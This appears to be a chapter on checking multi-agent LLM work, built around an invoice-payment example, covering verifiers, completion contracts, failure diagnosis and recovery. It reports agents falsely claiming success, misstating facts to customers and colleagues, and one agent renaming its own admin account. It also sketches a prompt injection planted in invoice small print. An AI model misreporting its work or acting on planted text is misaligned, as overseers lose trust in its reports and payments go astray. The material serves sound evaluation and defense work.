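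One possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves less for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop models from favoring their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how hard the errors were to spot.

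Still, a different model isn't always the better verifier. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check individual steps of difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own work, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's work and better on its own. All the models caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. How hard the worker's mistakes are to spot can matter more than whether the verifier is related to the worker.

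A verifier can also be useful because it has different information. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can improve on its own work if it compares several attempts, concentrates on one disputed claim, or looks up evidence that the first attempts missed. In the invoice job, a second model that receives only "quantity received: 50" from the first worker will approve the payment, no matter which company built the model. If the second model checks the scanned receiving report itself, it might read 45 instead. Where the warehouse keeps its own count, a program should compare that count with the reported quantity.

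None of this recovers a requirement missing from the request. A company can look for such gaps by running its tests on old cases. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) automates a similar process by having a model draft sets of Python checks and then refining them with a development set of examples. For the invoice job, the examples could be last year's invoices, including the payments that turned out to be wrong. If one of those payments was for goods that never arrived, tests that use only purchase orders will accept it, and someone can add the receiving report to the tests before the system pays anything.

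## Checking whether the task was really done

Suppose every step of the invoice job has passed its tests and the last worker reports that all 380 matching invoices are paid, but the ledger shows only 379 payments. The report is a *false success*, an agent's claim that a task is done when the state of the system shows it is not. Somebody would probably investigate a crash or a refusal, but after a false success the orchestrator closes the task, and the company may learn of the missing payment only when the supplier complains.

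### How common false success is

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents handle customer requests such as refunds and flight changes. A program compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent can't pass just by writing a convincing message. Agents failed 1,730 runs.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
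|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it differs from the other domains in further ways. The share also varied by model, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the request should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

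There were 616 false successes, or 6% of all runs. A company that sees only the agents' reports needs to know what share of "done" reports are false. That share is 7% if all 8,146 successful runs ended with a "done" report, and higher if some did not.

These figures depend on how Advani sorted the failures, using phrases in the agent's closing message. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or "I am sorry" as an admission of failure. Advani labelled messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as unclear. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But the rule doesn't test whether the claim itself is false. If an agent cancels one order, forgets the second and writes "Your order has been cancelled", the run counts as a false success even though the sentence is true. "I am sorry for the wait, your refund has been processed" counts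 as unclear even if no refund exists.

On AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the labels don't depend on wording. Agents using four older models, including GPT-4o, recorded "success" in 75.8% of their 1,879 failed runs. This figure excludes two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the result.

An agent's admission of failure is much more credible than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. In all nine reports that the record did not support, the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

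The same asymmetry appears when agents test their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They rebuilt the system as it was when each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the official test on it. The agents almost always checked their solutions, but they detected only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those. When an agent's check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when the check found none, the solution was right only 52% of the time. A passed self-check is therefore weak evidence that a task is done.

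### Judges that read the transcript

A company could instead have an *LLM judge*, a language model used as a verifier, read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five prompts and measured their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

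The best result on tau2-bench was 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and the agent's closing message hidden from it. Telling the judges exactly what the task required didn't help, and neither did a checklist of things to verify. The judges seemed to rely on the agents' tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

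Simple text classifiers did better. They learn from labelled runs which words and pairs of words tend to appear in false successes. On tasks outside their training data, they scored between 0.83 and 0.85. One took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. But they learn the vocabulary of a particular business. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

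Another of Advani's comparisons is less convincing. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, the reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. With a share that high, even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs could find only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so it gives a fairer comparison.

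The AppWorld test of the judges contained only failed runs. In half of them the agent falsely claimed success, and in the other half it admitted failure. A judge that correctly marked every run as failed, with equal confidence, would score 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.54 is little evidence of their ability. The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but it was also separating false claims from admitted failures, which a company could do by reading the status field.

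*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a more favourable result. At the end of each tau2-bench run, the agent's own model read up to eight of the last messages, without access to the database, and accepted or rejected the result. On retail tasks, it rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and the check cost less than a cent per run. In a small airline test, it again rejected 61% of wrong runs, but also 7 of 17 correct ones. The wrong runs included those in which the agent openly gave up, which are easier to spot than false successes. The check also came after any refunds and cancellations had gone through, and a rejection did not undo them.

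### The right result by the wrong route

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the system in the correct final state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. An example is the worker who paid twenty invoices without comparing them and happened to be right.

Cao and colleagues took runs that had passed the database check in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 judge each one on six conditions. A run counted as a success only if the agent followed company policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data as the tools returned it, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

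| Model | Retail success | Retail, all six conditions met | Airline success | Airline, all six conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt. Mistral did better than Kimi on retail tasks by the ordinary measure but worse by the strict one. The researchers also gave each agent four attempts at every task. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts for 58% of the retail tasks, but met all the conditions every time for only 24%, the highest such figure for any model in either domain.

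In one run, Kimi moved a customer to the right flight but said it left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. When the system refused the customer's chosen refund method, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. The database was as expected, so the run passed. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership. It then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so this run passed too, although the colleague could have granted compensation based on the summary.

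The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. The strict measure also treats all violations alike, so a wrong statement about baggage disqualifies a run just as a forbidden cancellation does. Only 24% to 35% of the violations in these airline runs were actions or decisions that broke policy, so a company that cares mainly about unauthorised actions would count far fewer corrupt successes.

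A judge can find such violations only if its input contains them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some of these faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with such faults, depending on the fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

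When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trajectory and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. But it then largely overlooked the reply. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, the model caught one of the four every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A smaller model flagged 99% of all the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct one.

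A company should therefore have the result, the procedure and the report checked separately. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) scores all three. If an agent fixes a bug without touching any protected file but never runs the tests on its final version, it passes on the result and the procedure but fails on the evidence for its report. A check of the final state alone would miss this failure, as well as false reports that later come true. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), a tool rejected two agents' attempts to deliver some audio clips. One agent admitted the failure, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later delivered them and received full reward.

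### Letting the verifier inspect the system

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the worker did not use. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate model checks the work whenever an agent tries to finish. This checker receives the original task and access to the machine, but never the agent's messages or plan, so the agent's account of its work can't sway it. The checker must also find the file or database that the task names, because the agent might have put the right answer in a different file. If the checker finds a gap, the agent has up to three rounds to fix it.

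In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps with agents that operate phones and computers. Their verifier first looks at which applications, folders and databases exist, and then turns the task into a list of requirements. To check whether a note was saved, for example, it might look for the text on the screen and then read the stored file. It can use the agent's own claim to decide where to look, but never as proof. It needs only one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement, but two separate readings to reject one. If the evidence is inconclusive, it gives no verdict.

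The table compares it with a judge that used the same model but received only a fixed selection of the agent's observations. Correct runs without a verdict count as not accepted.

| Test environment | Wrong runs accepted: judge | Wrong runs accepted: VeriCUA | Correct runs not accepted: judge | Correct runs not accepted: VeriCUA | No verdict from VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 15% | 8% | 30% | 12% | 18% |
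| Desktop (OSWorld) | 28% | 14% | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer wrong runs, but someone would still have to deal with the 18% to 30% it left undecided. It rejected about 80% of false completion reports. In the phone tests it had unrestricted access to the device, but a company's verifier may have much less. For example, a supplier is unlikely to let a customer's software read its accounts to confirm that a payment arrived.

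### Completion contracts

An orchestrator can also require a check of the system's state before closing a task. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a design in which agents may propose that a task is complete, but only a separate verifier with read-only access can accept the proposal. If the evidence is unclear, the task stays open. Nguyen and Tran did not measure whether this made more tasks succeed.

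Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, developed the idea into *completion contracts* and tested them on a live data service. The service stores files at several independently run sites, and changes take time to spread between them. In the main task, an agent had to copy a file to a particular site and confirm that it arrived.

An operator sets the contract before the agent receives the task. The contract specifies a condition that a program can check, who is responsible for meeting it, a start time, a deadline, and a recovery plan. In this case, the file's size in bytes at the target site had to equal its original size within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session checked the size every three seconds. Its readings never entered the agent's context, and the agent's report did not count as evidence.

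The program returns one of three verdicts. *Fulfilled* means at least one reading met the condition by the deadline. *Violated* means the program could read the state and the condition was not met in time. *NotDetermined* means the program could not read enough of the state to decide. A file that arrives after 31 seconds is still a violation. A later attempt may succeed, but the first verdict stays in the record.

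After a violation, the next step depends on the apparent cause:

- **The agent never made a valid request for the right target.** The system runs the agent again with the correct target. Some models, for instance, had entered a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request, but the file never moved.
- **The agent made a valid request in time, but the file had not arrived.** The system waits and checks again.
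- **Both went wrong.** The system runs the agent again and then waits.
- **The evidence is insufficient.** The system escalates the case and checks once more.

### Five ways to decide that a file has arrived

To compare contracts with more common methods, Orzechowski and colleagues ran seven models eight times each without enforcing any verdict. By the contract's standard, 33 of the 56 runs succeeded and 23 failed. They then worked out what each of five policies would have decided.

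| Policy | Failures accepted (of 23) | Successes refused (of 33) | Wrong share of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the agent's report | 21 | 9 | 47% |
| Accept unless a call fails or a health alarm goes off | 14 | 1 | 30% |
| Ask an LLM judge that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Read the state once, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 3% |
| Read the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0% |

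The last row has no errors because its policy defines which runs count as successes. Agents reported completion 45 times, but only 24 of those reports were true.

In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had checked something before reporting success. Six times it saw that nothing had reached the target and reported success anyway. Five times it took the service's acceptance of the transfer request as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it read the total size of a folder instead of the size of the file. In four or five cases (the paper gives both figures), the file did arrive, but after the deadline.

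Clearer instructions helped the agents do the work but did not make their reports reliable. When the researchers told agents the exact target, condition and deadline, and instructed them to keep checking, failures fell from 23 to 8 out of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

Health monitoring has a different weakness, because every component can work normally while the file is still on its way. The researchers ran another 56 tests with a 35-second delay added to the transfer, making the deadline impossible to meet. Health monitoring accepted 47 of them.

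On the first task, reading the state once looked almost as good as reading it until the deadline, but it did much worse on the second task, which was to delete a file from every site. It counted 9 of the 16 failed deletions as successful. A single reading can happen while a system is partway through a change, so a check that works for one operation may be unreliable for another.

### Why some judges are too lenient and others too strict

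Advani's judges accepted failures too readily, while the judge in the file-copying test accepted no failures but rejected 20 of 33 successes. In both studies, the judges had to decide from a transcript because they could not inspect the system, which would have shown whether the task was done.

The contents of the transcripts probably explain much of the difference. A customer-service transcript often ends with a confident message, which Advani's judges treated as a sign of success. A file transfer finishes after the service has accepted the request, so the transcript may show the accepted request but no evidence that the file arrived. A judge that requires such evidence cannot confirm that the task was done, even if the file arrives a few seconds later.

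Formatting also made the second judge look stricter. The researchers recorded NotDetermined when they could not parse its answer, and counted that as a refusal. This accounts for four of the 20 refused copies. On the deletion task, the judge refused all 40 successes, but 35 of those verdicts were NotDetermined, so formatting problems may explain most of the refusals. The two studies also used different judge models and prompts, so we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

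A judge that erred on the safe side in somebody else's test may not do so on a company's own tasks, so the company should measure both kinds of error on those tasks. Where possible, it should also show the judge the system's state, because a stricter prompt can't make up for missing evidence such as a bank record.

### When the verdict controls the run

Orzechowski and colleagues ran the copying task again with the contract enforced. The system accepted a report only after a Fulfilled verdict and otherwise tried to recover, for up to three cycles or about two minutes. It accepted all 56 runs under normal conditions and 53 of the 56 with the added delay. The other three ended with a statement that the result was unverified.

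Later readings contradicted none of the 109 accepted runs, though the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as 3.4% at 95% confidence. These readings checked file size, the same condition used to accept the runs, so they show that the copies stayed in place but can't reveal a flaw in that condition.

Only 27 of the 112 runs met their original deadline on the first attempt. The other 82 accepted runs missed it and needed recovery. The contract therefore made the final reports reliable and got more files copied eventually, but it didn't make the service faster. Matching the recovery method to the cause of the failure also mattered. The researchers estimate that a system that always waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal runs, because waiting can't help when the agent never made a valid request.

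Enforcement raised model spending by 5% to 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models with billing records. The checking program itself calls no model, and it used about a third of one processor core with 100 contracts open at once.

Rerunning the agent is safe when the task is to copy a file, since a second copy does no harm. But if a bank's records are slow to update, the contract could return Violated for a payment that has already gone out, and a rerun could pay the invoice twice. The system should therefore rerun the agent on an invoice only after the bank confirms that no payment is pending.

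### What a contract leaves unchecked

A contract guarantees only its stated condition. In the copying task, a corrupted file of the right size would pass, because the condition covered the number of bytes and not the contents. Comparing a hash of the copy with a hash of the original would catch this, but requires reading the whole file. In the invoice job, a payment sent to the wrong account would pass if the contract checked only the amount.

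Checks also miss side effects that the contract doesn't mention. For example, an agent could copy the right file but delete another. *Task-State Governance* (2026) addresses this by checking that the requested change was made and that the fields on a protected list haven't changed. That list covers only what somebody thought to include. For a ledger, a program can compare complete copies from before and after the run and reject any new entry that the task didn't call for.

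A single satisfactory reading is enough for a Fulfilled verdict. This works for a goal condition, but not for a rule that must hold throughout the run, such as the ban on paying an invoice twice. One reading that shows a violation should be enough to reject the run, and the readings must continue for as long as a worker can still make payments.

Orzechowski and colleagues designed their contracts for agents that make mistakes, and left deliberate evasion out of scope. A cheating agent could try to satisfy the condition without doing the task, for instance by placing a different file of the same size at the target site. Restricting the agent's tools makes this harder. In their tests, a separate control blocked all 117 attempts to use tools outside the approved set, including 64 calls to an operation that offered another way to place files. Nothing suggests these were attempts to cheat, but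 they show that agents will try routes the contract's author did not plan for.

For some goals, a program cannot check whether the task was done. For the report on whether to keep a supplier, a contract could cover the deadline, the dates and the sources, but a person still has to judge the recommendation. The orchestrator should mark the task as unverified until someone has judged it.

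## Finding where a run went wrong and recovering

When a check on the finished task fails, somebody has to find the cause. Suppose the company pays invoice 212 for 50 units when 45 arrived, because a worker misread the receiving report thirty steps before the payment. The workers that compared the documents and paid the invoice correctly used the number they were given, so rerunning either step would give the same result.

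*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run of this kind. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as totals for a two-night stay. A later check led to the correction of a separate mistake in the food and activity budget, but the lodging total stayed wrong to the end. In the paper's 1,140 failed runs, the error that caused the failure came a median of 48 steps before the end.

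### Naming a failure and locating it

Much of the research on this problem builds on two collections from 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 failure modes drawn from seven multi-agent frameworks. The modes cover problems with the design of the system or task (such as repeating finished steps), misalignment between agents (such as withholding information) and poor verification (such as stopping too early). Three people who labelled the same 15 runs agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the full set of 1,642 runs.

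These labels describe symptoms, and one symptom can have many causes that need different repairs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigned the mode "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a made-up fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. MAST also comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that modes such as a reset of the shared conversation don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

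The other collection, Who&When, records which agent was responsible and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering research questions. They looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a correct action at step $t$ and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. For a failed run, the decisive step is

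$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$. Three experts judged this by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

### How well automatic fault-finding works

In the 2025 paper, the best automatic method for finding the agent at fault gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step showed it the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time.

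*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does much better by first working out which steps used which earlier results. The system marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and then has a model choose the decisive error. In one run, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison although the table included it, and at step 19 the agents answered five films instead of six. Following the links between these steps shows that the error began in the comparison, since the table was correct.

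The table gives the highest accuracy that the two 2026 papers report on three collections.

| Collection | Origin of the errors | Mean length | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Ordinary runs | 22 steps | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | Planted in successful runs | 7.5 steps (whole collection) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Ordinary runs | 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |

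Better models alone don't explain the progress on Who&When. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log at once, none found the exact step where the run went wrong more than 17.9% of the time.

The high scores on Who&When Pro are probably due in large part to how its failures were created. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted one controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but ordinary failures often contain several mistakes, some of them harmless.

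The runs in LongRCA Bench are closer to those a company would have to diagnose, and the results are much worse. The test used a different and smaller model, so the length of the runs may not explain the whole gap. People also find it hard to agree on the exact step where a run went wrong. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then resolved the disagreements, and the best automatic method came within five steps of the final label in 37.4% of runs.

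Diagnosis at this level of accuracy can be useful to a company that has many failures to learn from. On one system, all three 2025 methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about single runs. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a program that revises an agent's written instructions. This raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with using the same program without the diagnoses.

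### What 95 failed runs contained

A run can start to go wrong before the decisive step. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), researchers at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across the whole sample, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, as when an agent passed a placeholder instead of a real access key to a tool, which then reported success.

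In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

However, this sample included only failed runs. It left out any run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

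An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused a loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would probably have repeated it. These judgements are based on reading the logs, and nobody reran the tasks.

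A language model, Claude, did that reading, using a separate instance for each run. It filled in 38 fields and had to cite a specific place in the log for every step it named. A program confirmed that the records followed the required format. The researchers also compared Claude's results with the human labels in Who&When, which they had not used in the annotation. Claude chose the same step as the human labels in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. One would expect a search for the origin of a failure to pick earlier steps, and the researchers checked the 11 later ones by hand. No person independently annotated the runs using the same scheme, so figures such as the 72% depend on one model's reading.

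A text search showed that the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. A fault-finding method can therefore score well on these runs by naming an agent that did not write the final answer.

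### Eighty-one turns of waiting

The same paper reconstructs a failure in which no single step looks dramatic. In a simulated software company, an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Alex. It guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, all without success. It then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

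The screen had shown the agent both a duplicate name in the directory and the wrong recipient on its message. Three simple controls could have helped: banning edits to user accounts during tasks that only need to read them, checking the recipient before sending, and calling a person after several identical turns. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but one of the company's administrator accounts would still have had the wrong name.

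### Retry, restore, compensate, escalate

Even slow recovery can help a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models runs in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible at every later step. About 11% of runs last 100 steps without an irreversible failure if nothing corrects errors, compared with about 64% if each error has a 25% chance of correction at every step.

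The simplest response is to retry the failed step. This works for temporary faults, such as a timeout while a worker reads an invoice, and the retry is safe in that case because reading an invoice twice changes nothing. Retrying an action with an external effect is safe only if the system has evidence that the first attempt did not go through, or if the receiving service recognises repeated requests.

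If the step's input was already wrong, the orchestrator can restore a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent's state. The checkpoint has to be from before the error, so the orchestrator needs to know where the error occurred. A checkpoint saved after the worker misread 45 as 50 still contains the 50. If the plan was wrong, the orchestrator also has to replan.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse external effects such as payments. These need *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 under the name *sagas*. For an overpaid invoice, the company could ask for a refund or deduct the excess from the supplier's next bill. Compensation can fail, for example if the supplier disputes the amount or has gone out of business.

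When the system can't determine what happened, or has no safe action left, it should escalate to a person. That person needs to know which payments went out, which ones the system could not confirm, and what it has already tried. Otherwise they may repeat a payment by hand.

### How an invoice gets paid twice

Suppose a worker submits the payment for invoice 212, the bank pays, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Ordinary software prevents a double payment with an *idempotency key*, a label attached to the request. If the software resends the identical request with the same key, the bank recognises it and returns the original result.

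An agent may write the request again from scratch. If the harness derives the key from the request's text, a small change in wording produces a new key, as in this invented example.

| | First request | Regenerated request |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 212 | 212 |
| Amount | $1,840.00 | 1840 USD |
| Note to supplier | Copier paper, invoice 212 | Payment for invoice 212 |
| Key derived from the text | a91f | 3c07 |

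The bank has never seen the key 3c07, so it pays again. The same thing can happen after a restore, because the restored agent has no record of the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a 2026 security study that produced a double payment this way.

The orchestrator can prevent this if it, and not the model, controls the identity of the operation:

1. Before the first attempt, it records "pay supplier 88, invoice 212, instalment 1" in a ledger of operations and derives the key from those facts alone.
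2. The harness attaches that key to every attempt, however the model words the request.
3. If no confirmation arrives, the ledger entry becomes "unknown". The harness asks the bank whether a payment with that key exists or is pending.
4. If the payment exists, the harness records its reference number. If the bank confirms that there is none, the harness sends the request again with the same key. If the bank can't say, a person decides.

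The ledger has to be stored outside the agent's checkpoints, or a restore would erase the entry along with the agent's memory. The key has to include the instalment number, or a legitimate second instalment would look like a duplicate. If the key also included a number that changes on every attempt, no duplicate would ever match.

The same paper cites two 2026 benchmarks that measure duplicated effects. In UndoBench, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, adding a key to every write lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Keys work only with services that support them, so reading back the real state is still necessary with other services.

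### When the recovery machinery is at fault

The software that handles retries, checkpoints and checks has faults of its own. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) covers 147 incidents on one commercial platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one incident, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes until a person stopped the run. The platform had controls that stop an agent after too many errors, but they didn't trigger because all 54 calls succeeded.

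To catch such loops, the platform also checked for repairs that made no progress. It compared failure identifiers from one round to the next, but for some failures the identifier was only the name of the failed check, which stayed the same whether an agent had fixed four defects or none. The platform therefore marked every repair of those failures as stalled on the third round. One run fell from six finished components to three, and the first component it lost had improved from a crash to only two failing tests.

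When a test failed because of two components, the platform reopened all five components associated with the test scenario. The agents responsible for the three working components tried to fix them and broke them. After the team changed the routing to follow the missing step in the chain of effects, the platform reopened only two components in the same case.

Leftover effects also distorted the platform's test results. The platform cleaned the workspace between attempts, but an event log outside it collected 21 events over six checks of one component. A test that expected exactly one event found three, some from earlier attempts, so the component failed although its code was correct. Reading back the real state therefore helps only if the verifier can tell which attempt caused each effect.

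In twelve incidents, the platform's checks blocked correct work. In the worst one, 107 agent turns produced no accepted change, because the platform had misdiagnosed the fault and barred the agent from the file that contained it. The platform now tests thirteen of its checks against known-good work every time it starts, and does not start if any of them rejects that work. The tests take about 36 milliseconds. A company could test its own checks the same way, using a few dozen invoices that it knows are payable.

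Shaikh and colleagues diagnosed these incidents on a platform they had built, and the record over-represents failures that seemed interesting enough to write down. In most cases, though, they confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and seeing the failure return. They did not compare the platform with and without their full set of remedies. They have also specified a ledger of external effects but not built it.

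### Approvals that go stale

Recovery often changes work that somebody has already approved. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, a company with an AI design product, handles this in software development. Its agents coordinate through a shared repository rather than by passing messages to one another. Each one reads the current state of the work from the repository, does one kind of job, records the evidence and stops.

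An approval in this system can be used only once. It counts only if a trusted person issued it for the specific task, action and environment, and if it names the exact version of the work. Any change to the code cancels both the approval and the test results for the old version. The reply must also contain the approval phrase and nothing else. One reply that included other words didn't count, and the agents waited two more hours for an exact one.

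In one case, a review led to a new version of some code about 40 minutes after the old version had passed its tests. The system invalidated the earlier approval and evidence. An hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the project, and it stopped instead of relying on them.

To avoid duplicate effects, each agent in the system also checks for an existing result before it writes, labels its records by task, phase and version, and temporarily claims the work. Two agents can still act at once because the claim is a convention, not a true lock.

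The evidence is 50 records from this one company, analysed by the system's main designer. Five code changes reached the stage of approval for testing. Three went on to a test release with evidence from the running software, and two stopped. Pang and colleagues trace only one episode of this kind in detail, the one with the new version. Nobody deliberately interrupted a run to test whether it would recover without duplicating anything.

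In the invoice job, a manager's approval could include a hash of each payment's supplier, account and amount. If a worker later corrects one account number, only that payment needs a new approval and the other 379 can go ahead. The payment tool should check the hash just before it pays, as with the supplier's bank account.

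## When hostile input reaches the plan

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as text in the same input, so it can mistake one for the other. In a *prompt injection*, somebody plants text in material an agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward all its owner's messages to a third party.

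In the invoice job, a supplier could use small print on invoice 212 to ask any software that reads it to pay a new bank account, and to claim that the comparison has already been done. The agent can't solve this by ignoring everything that sounds like an instruction, because an honest invoice also includes a request for payment by a certain date.

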